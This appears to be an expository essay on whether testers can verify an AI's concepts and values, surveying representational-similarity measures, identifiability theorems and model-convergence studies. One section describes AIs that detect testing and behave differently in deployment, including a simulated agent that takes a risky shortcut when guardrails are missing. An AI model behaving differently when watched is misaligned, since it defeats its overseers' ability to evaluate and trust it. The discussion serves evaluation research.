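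Earlier work had shown that if two such models, at least one of them diverse, give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear map, meaning that some combination of stretching, rotating and shearing turns one into the other. But two models that developers train separately will almost never agree exactly. The usual measure of how far apart their outputs are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

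the average over inputs of Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ),

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero only when the two agree.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models' distributions can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from being linear transformations of each other.

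For example, suppose two models label pictures of four mushrooms using two-dimensional embeddings. Each label has an unembedding of length ρ. In the first model, the unembedding for the chanterelle points north, the jack-o'-lantern east, the death cap south and the puffball west. In the second model, the jack-o'-lantern points south and the death cap east, while the other two are unchanged. In both models, each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct label's unembedding.

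| ρ | Probability of the right label | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

As ρ grows, both models give the right answer a probability close to 1 and the KL divergence nearly vanishes, but the embeddings don't change. In the first model the chanterelle is opposite the death cap, and in the second the two are at right angles. No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because linear maps take opposite points to opposite points. The least likely wrong label differs between the models, but both give all the wrong labels so little probability that this difference hardly affects the KL divergence.

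This also happens in practice. When Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, some that performed about equally well had substantially different representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations, so larger models may have less of this problem.

The last column of the table gives the logit distance, which is the typical size of the difference between two models' lists of logits. In the example, it grows while the KL divergence shrinks. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that a small logit distance does guarantee similar embeddings, up to a linear map. The guarantee weakens if a model's logits hardly vary in some direction.

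They also showed that the KL divergence gives a guarantee of sorts when neither model ever assigns any output a probability below some number τ. In that case

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1 in 50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. With a factor that large, the bound is almost uninformative unless the divergence is tiny.

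The choice of measure matters in practice when developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Nielsen and colleagues trained students on images with labelled attributes. A student trained to match its teacher's logits kept much of the teacher's structure, so a simple linear readout could still tell the attributes apart, but one trained to minimise the KL divergence mostly lost that structure.

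A tester can't apply these theorems to herself and an AI, because they are about two models with the same list of outputs and the same number of dimensions, and a person has no such list or dimensions. At best she could compare a new model with one she already had reason to trust. She would also need the logits of outputs that the model almost never produces, which an ordinary transcript doesn't contain.

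The theorems also cover only the last representation before the output. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026) extends a similar result to earlier layers, for cases where training one model repeatedly leads to the same outputs. The representations then nearly match between runs, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, as long as the rest of the network doesn't stretch or squeeze distances much. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to test directly.

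Nelson and colleagues call representations statistically identifiable if training the same model again produces the same ones, and structurally identifiable if they match the real factors that produced the data. Representations can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, two wolf classifiers could agree perfectly because both depend on snow. To establish structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues need a further assumption about how the world generates the data. With a model of microscope images, their method separated real differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches.

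These results don't show which values a model has. Two models that have the same embeddings and give the same probabilities also have the same policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that many different goals could still lie behind that policy.

### When an AI can tell that it is being tested

Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows that no finite set of tests can distinguish two possible AIs that behave the same way in every interaction the tests can include, even if they behave differently elsewhere. The test results have the same distribution for both AIs, so no way of scoring the results can tell the two apart. The tests can therefore identify only a class of policies that all behave alike under test.

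The conclusion follows almost immediately from those assumptions. The important one is that such a pair of AIs is possible, which is hard to deny for a large model facing a finite test. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not as a proof that testing is useless.

The class gets larger if an AI's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested. A tester could otherwise hope to ask every kind of question that matters, but such an AI may answer one way in the test and another way when a customer asks the same question. The AI doesn't have to understand what a test is. Its behaviour only has to vary with some difference between testing and ordinary use, such as tidier wording in the test questions.

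Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in later use. One agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. Another finds its way by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A third has the goal of saving steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. All three behave safely in the test. The second agent has a poor concept of a safe path and the third has different values, so the test can't even distinguish a mismatch of concepts from a mismatch of values.

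There is some evidence that this inflates the scores of real models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models given extra training on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

A tester can limit the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro proved that if I is the amount of information an AI's observations carry about whether it is in a test, then

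V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest possible difference between the probability of any response in testing and in use. If the best available cue lets the AI guess correctly 55 percent of the time, when chance is 50, then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1. So a response that occurs 20 percent of the time in use must occur at least 10 percent of the time in testing, and the tester will probably see it. If the AI can always tell, the bound rules out nothing. Even 0.1 is a loose limit for an act that should never happen.

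### What behaviour can establish

Failures are much better evidence than successes. If an AI must never reveal a patient's records, one transcript in which it reveals them proves that it fails the requirement. The tester doesn't need to know what concepts the AI has or how rational it is.

A failure doesn't prove that the AI has bad values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and that a misaligned one can happen to cause none. The paper also says the tester should set the requirement in advance, because almost any harmful result can look "unintended" afterwards.

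Good behaviour supports limited claims. Suppose the tester draws 3,000 cases at random from those the AI will actually face, and the AI fails in none of them. If it can't tell these cases from ordinary work, she can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. Like Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantee, this holds whatever the AI's concepts are, provided she would recognise a failure. Tests can also show how well the AI behaves after particular changes, such as new wording or a different language.

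The tester can't extend such a claim to every possible input, because finite observations can't generally certify a system over an unlimited range. She can widen the range gradually, and how much she learns depends on which cases she adds. If she takes a forager to another wood and he picks a poisonous jack-o'-lantern mushroom, she learns that he isn't safe to send out alone, but she still has to find out why he picked it.

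## How is similarity between two systems' representations measured?

If a tester can't tell from behaviour which concepts an AI has, they might compare its internal states with a person's. But the two sets of states have no common units. A model might encode a mushroom as 4,000 numbers while a brain scan gives 20,000 readings, and nobody knows which reading corresponds to which number. Philosophers debated whether such a comparison makes sense long before chatbots existed.

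### Positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that a neural network's concepts are positions in a space. Each unit supplies one dimension, so every input has a position, and inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together. On this view, two people share a concept if it has the same position in both their spaces. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2009) describes the general problem as finding the proper criterion for mapping one person's concepts onto another's while preserving their meaning.

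Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that positions are comparable only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same. They called the question of when two dimensions mean the same "just the old semantic identity problem back again". *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) gives the example of two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks, so Churchland's proposal doesn't determine how similar their concepts are. A tester faces the same problem when an AI has a feature she lacks.

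Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two networks can be compared by the distances between points within each network, without matching their dimensions. If red is closer to purple than to green in one network, one can check whether the same is true in another, however many dimensions each has.

Laakso and Cottrell compared small networks that had learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Three groups of networks received light readings, encoded as decimals, binary digits or bumps of activity across a row of units. A fourth group received only the digits of each sample's serial number. Laakso and Cottrell likened the groups to species with different senses. They measured the distances between samples in each network's middle layer and correlated those distances across networks. The correlations were all above 0.87 within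 a group, and above 0.8 between the three groups that received light readings. The size of the middle layer hardly mattered, since networks with three to ten units in that layer had an average correlation of 0.93 with others in their group.

The agreement between species is less impressive because the decimal and bump encodings already had almost perfectly correlated distances before any learning. The serial numbers were the real test, and in a second experiment, networks that used them had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that used light readings. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low correlation to shorter training. They also trained every network on the same five colour labels, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems that sort the world into different categories.

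Churchland called the work "a decisive answer" to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused the space in these experiments, whose dimensions are units in a network, with the space in a theory of meaning, whose dimensions are properties such as redness or distance from Guadalajara. Even with a perfect method of matching brain states, someone would still have to argue that matching states have matching meanings.

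They also pointed out that things are only ever similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without the tiger, but it is much more dangerous. I think Laakso and Cottrell showed how to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions, but that a test of values based on their result could still miss a difference that matters.

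### Four measures

Suppose both systems receive the same n inputs. Let X be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number in the first system's representation, and let Y be the same for the second system. We subtract each column's average from its entries, so that every column averages zero. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is essentially Laakso and Cottrell's method. It takes the distance between every pair of rows in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists:

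RSA = corr(distances in X, distances in Y).

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how strongly the numbers in one system vary with the numbers in the other:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection Q, with columns of zeros added to the narrower table if the widths differ:

Procrustes = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖.

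Mutual nearest neighbours looks only at which inputs are closest together. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first system, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second, the score is the average share of neighbours that they have in common:

(1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

| Measure | Perfect score | Changes to one representation that don't affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, with straight-line distances | 1 | shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling it |
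| Linear CKA | 1 | shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling it |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | shifting, rotating or reflecting it |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1 | all of these, and any distortion that keeps the same neighbours |

Three mushrooms can illustrate how the measures work. A forager who groups mushrooms by whether they are good to eat places chanterelles close to penny buns, which are brown and edible, and far from jack-o'-lanterns, which are poisonous. Model A has the same arrangement, but with every distance doubled. Model B groups mushrooms mostly by colour, so it places chanterelles closer to jack-o'-lanterns, which are also orange, than to penny buns.

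| Pair | Forager | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle and penny bun | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Penny bun and jack-o'-lantern | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Chanterelle and jack-o'-lantern | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Model A's distances are double the forager's, so the two lists have a correlation of exactly 1. Model B's distances and the forager's both average 3.33. The forager's distances differ from that average by −2.33, 0.67 and 1.67, and model B's differ by 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33. The products of the paired differences add up to −7.33. The squared differences in each list add up to 8.67, so the correlation is −7.33/8.67, or about −0.85.

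In all three systems, the two shorter distances add up to the longest, so the mushrooms lie on a line. The other scores follow from their positions on that line.

| Measure | Forager and model A | Forager and model B |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1 | −0.85 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.02 |
| Procrustes distance | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | 1 | 0 |

Procrustes distance makes model A look almost as bad as model B, but only because it counts the difference in size. If the tester first rescales the representations to the same size, model A's distance falls to zero and model B's stays at 4.9. With RSA, the tester can also choose to correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves, as many researchers do, and model B then scores −1.

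### A high score with the important feature missing

Suppose a full representation has ten uncorrelated features. Nine have a variance of 1 and the tenth has a variance of 0.1, which means that it varies much less from one input to the next. An AI has the first nine and lacks the tenth. The linear CKA between the full representation and the AI's is

9 / (√9.01 × √9) ≈ 0.999.

But the tenth feature may be the only one the tester values. If so, the AI can't detect anything she cares about, and its teaching risk, which measures how much a hidden feature can affect the reward, is at its maximum of 1.

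An AI that has only the tenth feature can represent everything she values, but its CKA with the full representation is about 0.03. If she chose between the two AIs by their scores, she would choose the wrong one.

CKA gives a feature more influence the more it varies, but how much a feature varies has little to do with how much anyone values it. Recording the tenth feature in millimetres instead of centimetres would multiply its variance by 100 and lower the first AI's score from 0.999 to 0.29. Giving every feature the same variance doesn't solve the problem, because an AI missing one feature would still score 0.95 with ten features and 0.9995 with a thousand.

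Other measures do no better here. Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation, which is about 1 percent of the full representation's variance. RSA on squared distances again gives 0.999 if the features are normally distributed. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the best-matching combinations of numbers in the two systems, gives a perfect score because each of the AI's nine features has an exact match.

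### Choosing what to compare

The formula is only one of the choices behind a similarity score. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which two systems' internal representations agree, and describe five things that researchers choose when they study it:

- the data, meaning the inputs that both systems receive;
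- the systems themselves;
- the measurements taken of each system;
- the embedding, which turns those measurements into points in a space;
- the alignment function, which turns the two sets of points into a score.

One study compared how people and macaque monkeys represent pictures. The researchers measured the monkeys' brain activity with electrodes and the people's with a scanner, then compared the distances between pictures in the two sets of measurements. A tester is unlikely to scan anyone's brain, but she can ask people how similar things are and turn their answers into a map with a standard technique called multidimensional scaling. She would then be comparing an AI's internal states with people's judgments, and a low similarity score could come from the way she collected the judgments.

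Some researchers only want to measure alignment, while others want to bring two representations into a common space or make one system more like the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can probably turn one high-dimensional representation into another, so researchers should test any such map on inputs they didn't use to fit it.

The choice of inputs alone can determine the measured similarity. For example, the two foragers, one sorting by species and the other by colour, could each represent a mushroom as 1 for keep or 0 for throw out. We can compare them on a basket of equal numbers of chanterelles and death caps, with and without some jack-o'-lanterns.

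| Share of jack-o'-lanterns in the basket | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.96 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.25 |

The foragers' concepts are the same in every row. A tester who used the basket from the first wood would find perfect similarity, and one who included a few jack-o'-lanterns might well dismiss the small drop in similarity as noise.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measured how much such choices matter when the right arrangement is known. Since the 1950s, phoneticians have mapped vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which anyone can calculate from a recording. The paper used RSA to score how well each of 27 representations reproduced this map in 15 languages. The representations included trained speech models, untrained networks and simple descriptions of the sound.

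In English, the trained speech models beat the simple descriptions by 0.0545. But two researchers who each picked five English vowels at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap they were trying to measure. The gap depended on which vowels they compared and hardly at all on how many. Raising the number from five to 28 changed the average gap by only 0.005.

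Random sets of vowels may be stranger than any a researcher would pick. When Khaous and Wisniewski allowed only sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the effect of the choice of vowels shrank by a fifth but was still twice the size of the gap.

Grouping the inputs differently also changed the comparison. Merging the 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03. A tester who uses broad categories might make a poor match look better. For example, if she averages all the calm residents of a care home together, she cannot see whether the AI separates the contented ones from the sedated ones.

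The rankings of the 27 representations were more stable than the gaps between them. Rankings based on two random sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation fell to 0.54 with sets of five. The study's largest effect comes from English alone, and vowels are an unusually tidy subject, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to other concepts. The effects could easily be worse for values, because there is no known map of a concept like loneliness to check the answers against.

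### Do the measures agree?

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared seven measures on 35 image models. All the models had learned from the same collection of pictures, but they belonged to six families that differed in design or in whether they had learned from labels. The team asked how well each measure could tell the families apart, and calculated

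d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / typical spread.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual units) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction of one system from the other | 2.09 |
| CCA, weighted version | 1.55 |
| CCA, version that first drops minor directions | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit one representation to another, those that allow more flexible maps were worse at separating the families. This is roughly as expected, because a flexible map can remove the differences between families.

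A measure with a low d′ isn't necessarily bad. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Measuring the Measures*, an earlier study of the same 35 models, that their standard is a human intuition that models from one family should cluster together. Models from different families may represent some things in the same way, and a measure that detects this would do worse on their test. The test also doesn't assess values, so a measure could be excellent at recognising a model's design and still miss the feature that a tester cares about.

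Khaous and Wisniewski found more agreement between measures, though much of it came from easy cases. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked their 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. But the 27 included controls such as untrained networks, which any sensible measure will rank below a trained speech model. Without the controls, the correlations for the remaining 16 representations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and for English alone RSA and Procrustes correlated at only 0.64. A tester would usually be choosing between trained models, where the measures agree less.

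Researchers can misinterpret even a single measure. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how drawing the wrong conclusions about mechanism from representational similarity analysis (RSA) could have led researchers to contradictory findings about whether neural networks represent images as primates do.

### What a claim of similarity has to include

One response to disagreements about similarity is that the researchers are often making different claims. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about representations is incomplete unless it states which transformations change only how a representation is described. If rotations are included, two representations that differ only by a rotation count as the same. If all reversible linear maps are included, two representations can count as the same even when the distances between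 points in one are quite different from those in the other.

A claim that two models' representations are similar is uninformative if the measure ignores too many kinds of difference between them. Suppose a researcher shows 1,000 pictures to two models that each use 4,000 numbers per picture. Unless some pictures' representations are exact linear combinations of others, a reversible linear map can turn either model's results into the other's, so a measure that ignores such maps will give a perfect score even if one model is untrained. A measure that ignores only rotations, reflections and shifts is too strict, because models with different widths and training goals will almost never match.

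A model's design also limits which claims about its representations make sense. Language models multiply one list of numbers, the query, by another, the key, to determine which earlier words to use. Doubling every query and halving every key doesn't change any output. More complicated changes of this kind alter the angles between queries, also without changing any output. Yao and colleagues conclude that these angles are not a property of what the model computes.

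They accept the objection that a developer has one particular model, whose angles are a fact about it, but say that a researcher who wants to make a more general claim has to show that the angles stay the same when the model is trained again. A tester has another reason to agree with them, because two versions of a model that compute the same outputs will make the same choices, so a score that differs between them can't be measuring those choices.

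Yao and colleagues add that a claim comparing two models also depends on the distribution of inputs, because representations can match on one set and differ on another. So "these foragers have similar concepts of a chanterelle" is incomplete without a measure and a set of inputs. Someone can check the claim that "their representations have a linear CKA of 0.96 on a basket with one jack-o'-lantern in a hundred", but that score doesn't show that the mushrooms are safe to eat.

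### Several measures for one purpose

Similarity scores can still be useful despite these problems. Wu and colleagues combined their seven measures using similarity network fusion, a method that strengthens the link between two models when several measures support it and weakens it otherwise. The combined result had a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. Averaging the scores did not achieve this. On brain scans, the method separated regions of the visual cortex nearly five times as well as any single measure.

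Part of the improvement may come from the fusion method itself, which emphasises each model's closest neighbours and weakens more distant links. That would tend to sharpen clusters even if the measures all contained the same information. Still, they do seem to differ in what they capture. Wu and colleagues recommend the combined score for finding broad groups and the individual scores for working out which properties make two systems similar.

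Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, similarly treat each measure as a separate test of how brain-like a model is. They advise researchers to choose a measure that is only as flexible as their scientific question requires. They also want models to match the brain in behaviour as well as in representation, since neither kind of match guarantees the other.

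A tester may have a narrower question, such as whether an AI distinguishes contented residents from sedated ones. A similarity score over everything the AI represents is a poor way to answer it. She can instead compare residents who are alike in every other respect she can think of. In the ten-feature example, this means holding the first nine features fixed. The full representation then varies only in the tenth feature and the AI's doesn't vary at all, so the difference that CKA had reduced to less than a thousandth is easy to see.

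This works for a feature that the tester has and the AI may lack. If the AI has the extra feature instead, CKA is again 0.999, because the order of the two systems doesn't affect the score. The tester is also no better able to vary that feature here than in a preference query.

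## How close are the concepts of current models to those of people?

A tester needs an AI's concepts to resemble those of people, but much of the research measures how closely AI models resemble one another. Models could all arrive at the same concepts and still differ from people.

### The odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, a person picks which of three pictures is least like the other two. Given three mushrooms, a chanterelle, a penny bun and a jack-o'-lantern, a forager looking for food would pick the poisonous jack-o'-lantern, while someone sorting by colour would pick the brown penny bun. The choice shows which similarities the person uses, without requiring them to rate similarity with numbers. A model can do the same task, since the two pictures with the most similar representations form the pair and the third is the odd one out.

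*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many vision models with people on the task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. It used 1.46 million answers that another team had collected from 5,301 people, with pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. People disagree about some sets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect predictor would match only about 67 percent of the answers. Guessing would match 33 percent.

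Models that scored higher on a standard image-labelling test agreed with people hardly any more than other models did (the correlation was only 0.10). A model's size and design made almost no difference either. The training data and training goal mattered more. Models trained on pictures with captions, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed with people substantially more.

Much of the gap seems to have arisen because the models encoded a good deal of the information people use but weighted it differently. The team fitted a linear map that stretched each model's representations to match some of the human answers. This improved agreement on new pictures and in two other experiments in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

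The exceptions are more worrying. Food and animals were easy to recover from the models' representations, but royal and sports-related objects were not. A crown and a throne belong together because of who uses them, which isn't visible in the objects themselves. Loneliness is probably more like royalty than food in this respect. The picture collection covers only concrete objects, so it can't show whether a model has the concept of loneliness.

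People use concepts for more than judging similarity. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023), 91 people delivered pictures to two imaginary dinosaurs and learned from feedback what each one liked. One might want only metal things, for example. Another 82 people chose between pictures worth different numbers of points. For each of 86 models, the researchers trained a simple predictor on the model's representations and tested how well it predicted people's choices.

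Versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, made the best predictions. In the dinosaur task, 16 models predicted people's choices better than the true rule did, presumably because they also captured some of people's mistakes. Larger models did better, contrary to the 2022 result. Models that other researchers had adjusted to be more human-like were not consistently better than the originals. Making a model more human-like in one respect may therefore not improve its predictions of people's choices, which are what a tester cares about.

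### Levels of generality

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024 preprint, published in *Nature* in November 2025) examines how models handle broad and narrow categories. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, people organise what they know in levels, from "pet dog" up to "animal", and models often fail to capture these levels. For example, a model might miss that a car and an aeroplane are both large metal vehicles. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate people's similarity judgments and used it to reorganise other models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this made the models more robust and better at generalising. So models can learn at least some of this structure from human judgments.

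*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that language models' broad categories matched people's fairly well, but their finer distinctions, such as which birds are most typical, matched much less. It explains concepts as a compromise between saving space and keeping meaning. For example, someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. The paper acknowledges that its measures don't cover every aspect of how people form and use concepts.

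These studies are about objects and animals, so a tester can't assume the results apply to moral concepts. In Contreras's study, AI judges matched people's ratings of guardedness much better than their ratings of deference, which suggests that a model may be close to people on one value-laden concept and further from them on another.

### Features that people don't use

The main argument that models use unfamiliar features comes from adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to change a model's answer. After such a change, a classifier can label a photograph of a dog as a cat even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person.

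Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that invisible changes to a picture can fool a classifier because it uses real patterns that people don't notice. They altered each picture in a training set in this way until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then kept that label. To a person, the pictures just look mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It must have learned this from the invisible changes, so those changes contain patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

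This is a feature mismatch. In ordinary photographs, the invisible patterns occur together with whiskers and ears, so the person and the classifier give the same labels even though they rely on different features.

Classifiers may differ from people in their senses rather than their concepts. A colour-blind person can have the same concept of a ripe tomato as anyone else and still pick a green one. If classifiers are like that, better image processing might solve the problem. The experiment doesn't settle this, but in either case the AI's choices depend on something the tester can't see. Such inputs may be very rare unless someone looks for them, but a system that searches hard for high-scoring options is in effect looking for them. The optimiser at the railway junction found the one wrong score in this way.

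An altered picture that fools one model often fools separately trained models too. Models may therefore resemble one another partly because they share features that people don't use.

### The case for convergence

There are nevertheless good reasons to expect capable minds to arrive at the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. The gas in a box, for example, affects things on the other side of the room almost entirely through a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure, rather than through the positions of individual molecules. Any agent that wants to predict the world at a distance, whether biological or artificial, does best to track those quantities. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world is like this, that everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will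 learn roughly the same ones.

Children's learning offers some support for the hypothesis. There are far more ways to group things than a child could rule out, yet she can often learn a word from a few examples, presumably because she already groups things much as her parents do. But she also has the same kind of brain as her parents, so this is weaker evidence about machines. If the hypothesis is true, it gives us a reason to think that training produces concepts of natural properties, which Lewis's argument about those properties lacked.

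In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a similar claim about neural networks. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data for different purposes, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. One argument for this is that far fewer ways of representing the world are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one. Another is based on an ideal learner that places things close together if they tend to occur together. Which things occur together is a fact about the world, so the learner should arrive at the same distances from photographs as from text.

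In one study, researchers gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The better a language model was at language, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a simplified world. As their data grow, two learners with different training goals come to rank all the distances between things in the same order, although the distances themselves still differ. This can take a lot of data. In simulations of a world with only 256 things, the team compared how learners ranked the distances among eight of them. No pair agreed completely after 270 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after 17 billion.

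The most concrete account of what models might be converging on comes from Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They suggest that models share a list of which attributes each object has. Each model encodes the list in its own way:

representation = Σ (weight × direction) + noise,

where the sum runs over the object's attributes. Which attributes go into the sum is a fact about the object, but the weights, directions and noise depend on the model. When the team used software to break representations down into a few components each, the components often agreed across models better than the full representations had. Models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones, as one would expect if more data reduces the noise.

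This account allows the kind of mismatch that causes problems for a tester. Two models could both classify a chanterelle as orange and edible, yet group it with different mushrooms because one gives more weight to colour and the other to edibility.

### How much similarity is chance?

Similarity scores can be high even for unrelated data. Two tables of random numbers, each with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, have a linear CKA of about 0.8, compared with about 0.2 if they have 256 columns. Larger models represent each input with more numbers, which is like having more columns, so they can look more alike for this reason alone. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives larger models more chances of a high score by accident. Comparing nearest neighbours is much less prone to inflated scores, since a row's ten nearest neighbours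 in one random table of 1,024 rows overlap with its ten in another by only about 1 percent on average.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had a random one, and measuring the similarity again many times. They chose a threshold τ that the shuffled data exceed only about 5 percent of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

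calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

They applied the same procedure to the best score over all layers. They then checked how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability across 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
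| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but find little evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The models did not converge on distances, even between close neighbours.

Training may make models less alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions of them. The average similarity between networks, measured by CKA, was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained models. They infer that much of the similarity among models comes from their shared design.

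The CKA scores are not corrected for chance, and random tables of about that size would also score around 0.8, so this comparison is hard to interpret by itself. But the untrained networks also shared 59 percent of their five nearest neighbours, while the trained ones shared 44 percent and chance would give less than 1 percent. Networks of similar design evidently place some of the same inputs close together before training, perhaps because those inputs share words.

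The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), and measuring shared neighbours showed the same pattern. In mathematics, they were more alike on the problems that most got right, possibly because there are few correct ways to do a sum. Resemblance among models is poor evidence that they have understood something correctly.

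### Shared categories, different details

The agreement that survived calibration concerned each item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024, which is a fairly broad neighbourhood. In a collection that small, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

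Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. As the collection grew, the overlap between vision and language models in an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Two language models, or two vision models, still had an overlap of 35 to 62 percent in the large collections. When the team instead compared the nearest 1 percent of items, the overlap between vision and language models stayed about the same as the collection grew. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

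Captions leave a lot out, which might explain the difference. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models don't continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues reported, at least when tests of reasoning and general knowledge are used to measure ability. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

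*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the overall arrangement does converge if one ignores distances. For each model, the researchers joined all the items into the shortest possible network of links, then counted how many links two models had in common. The number of shared links rose with ability, even after calibration. This result may not add much, though, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

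The results about distance are more informative. You et al. reduced the credit for a shared neighbour if the two models placed it at different distances. Agreement fell to 39 percent of its original level when a 10 percent difference removed nearly two thirds of the credit, and to 6 percent when a 1 percent difference removed as much. A stricter rule was bound to lower agreement, but the tendency for more capable models to agree more also weakened.

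### Did the calibration remove the trend?

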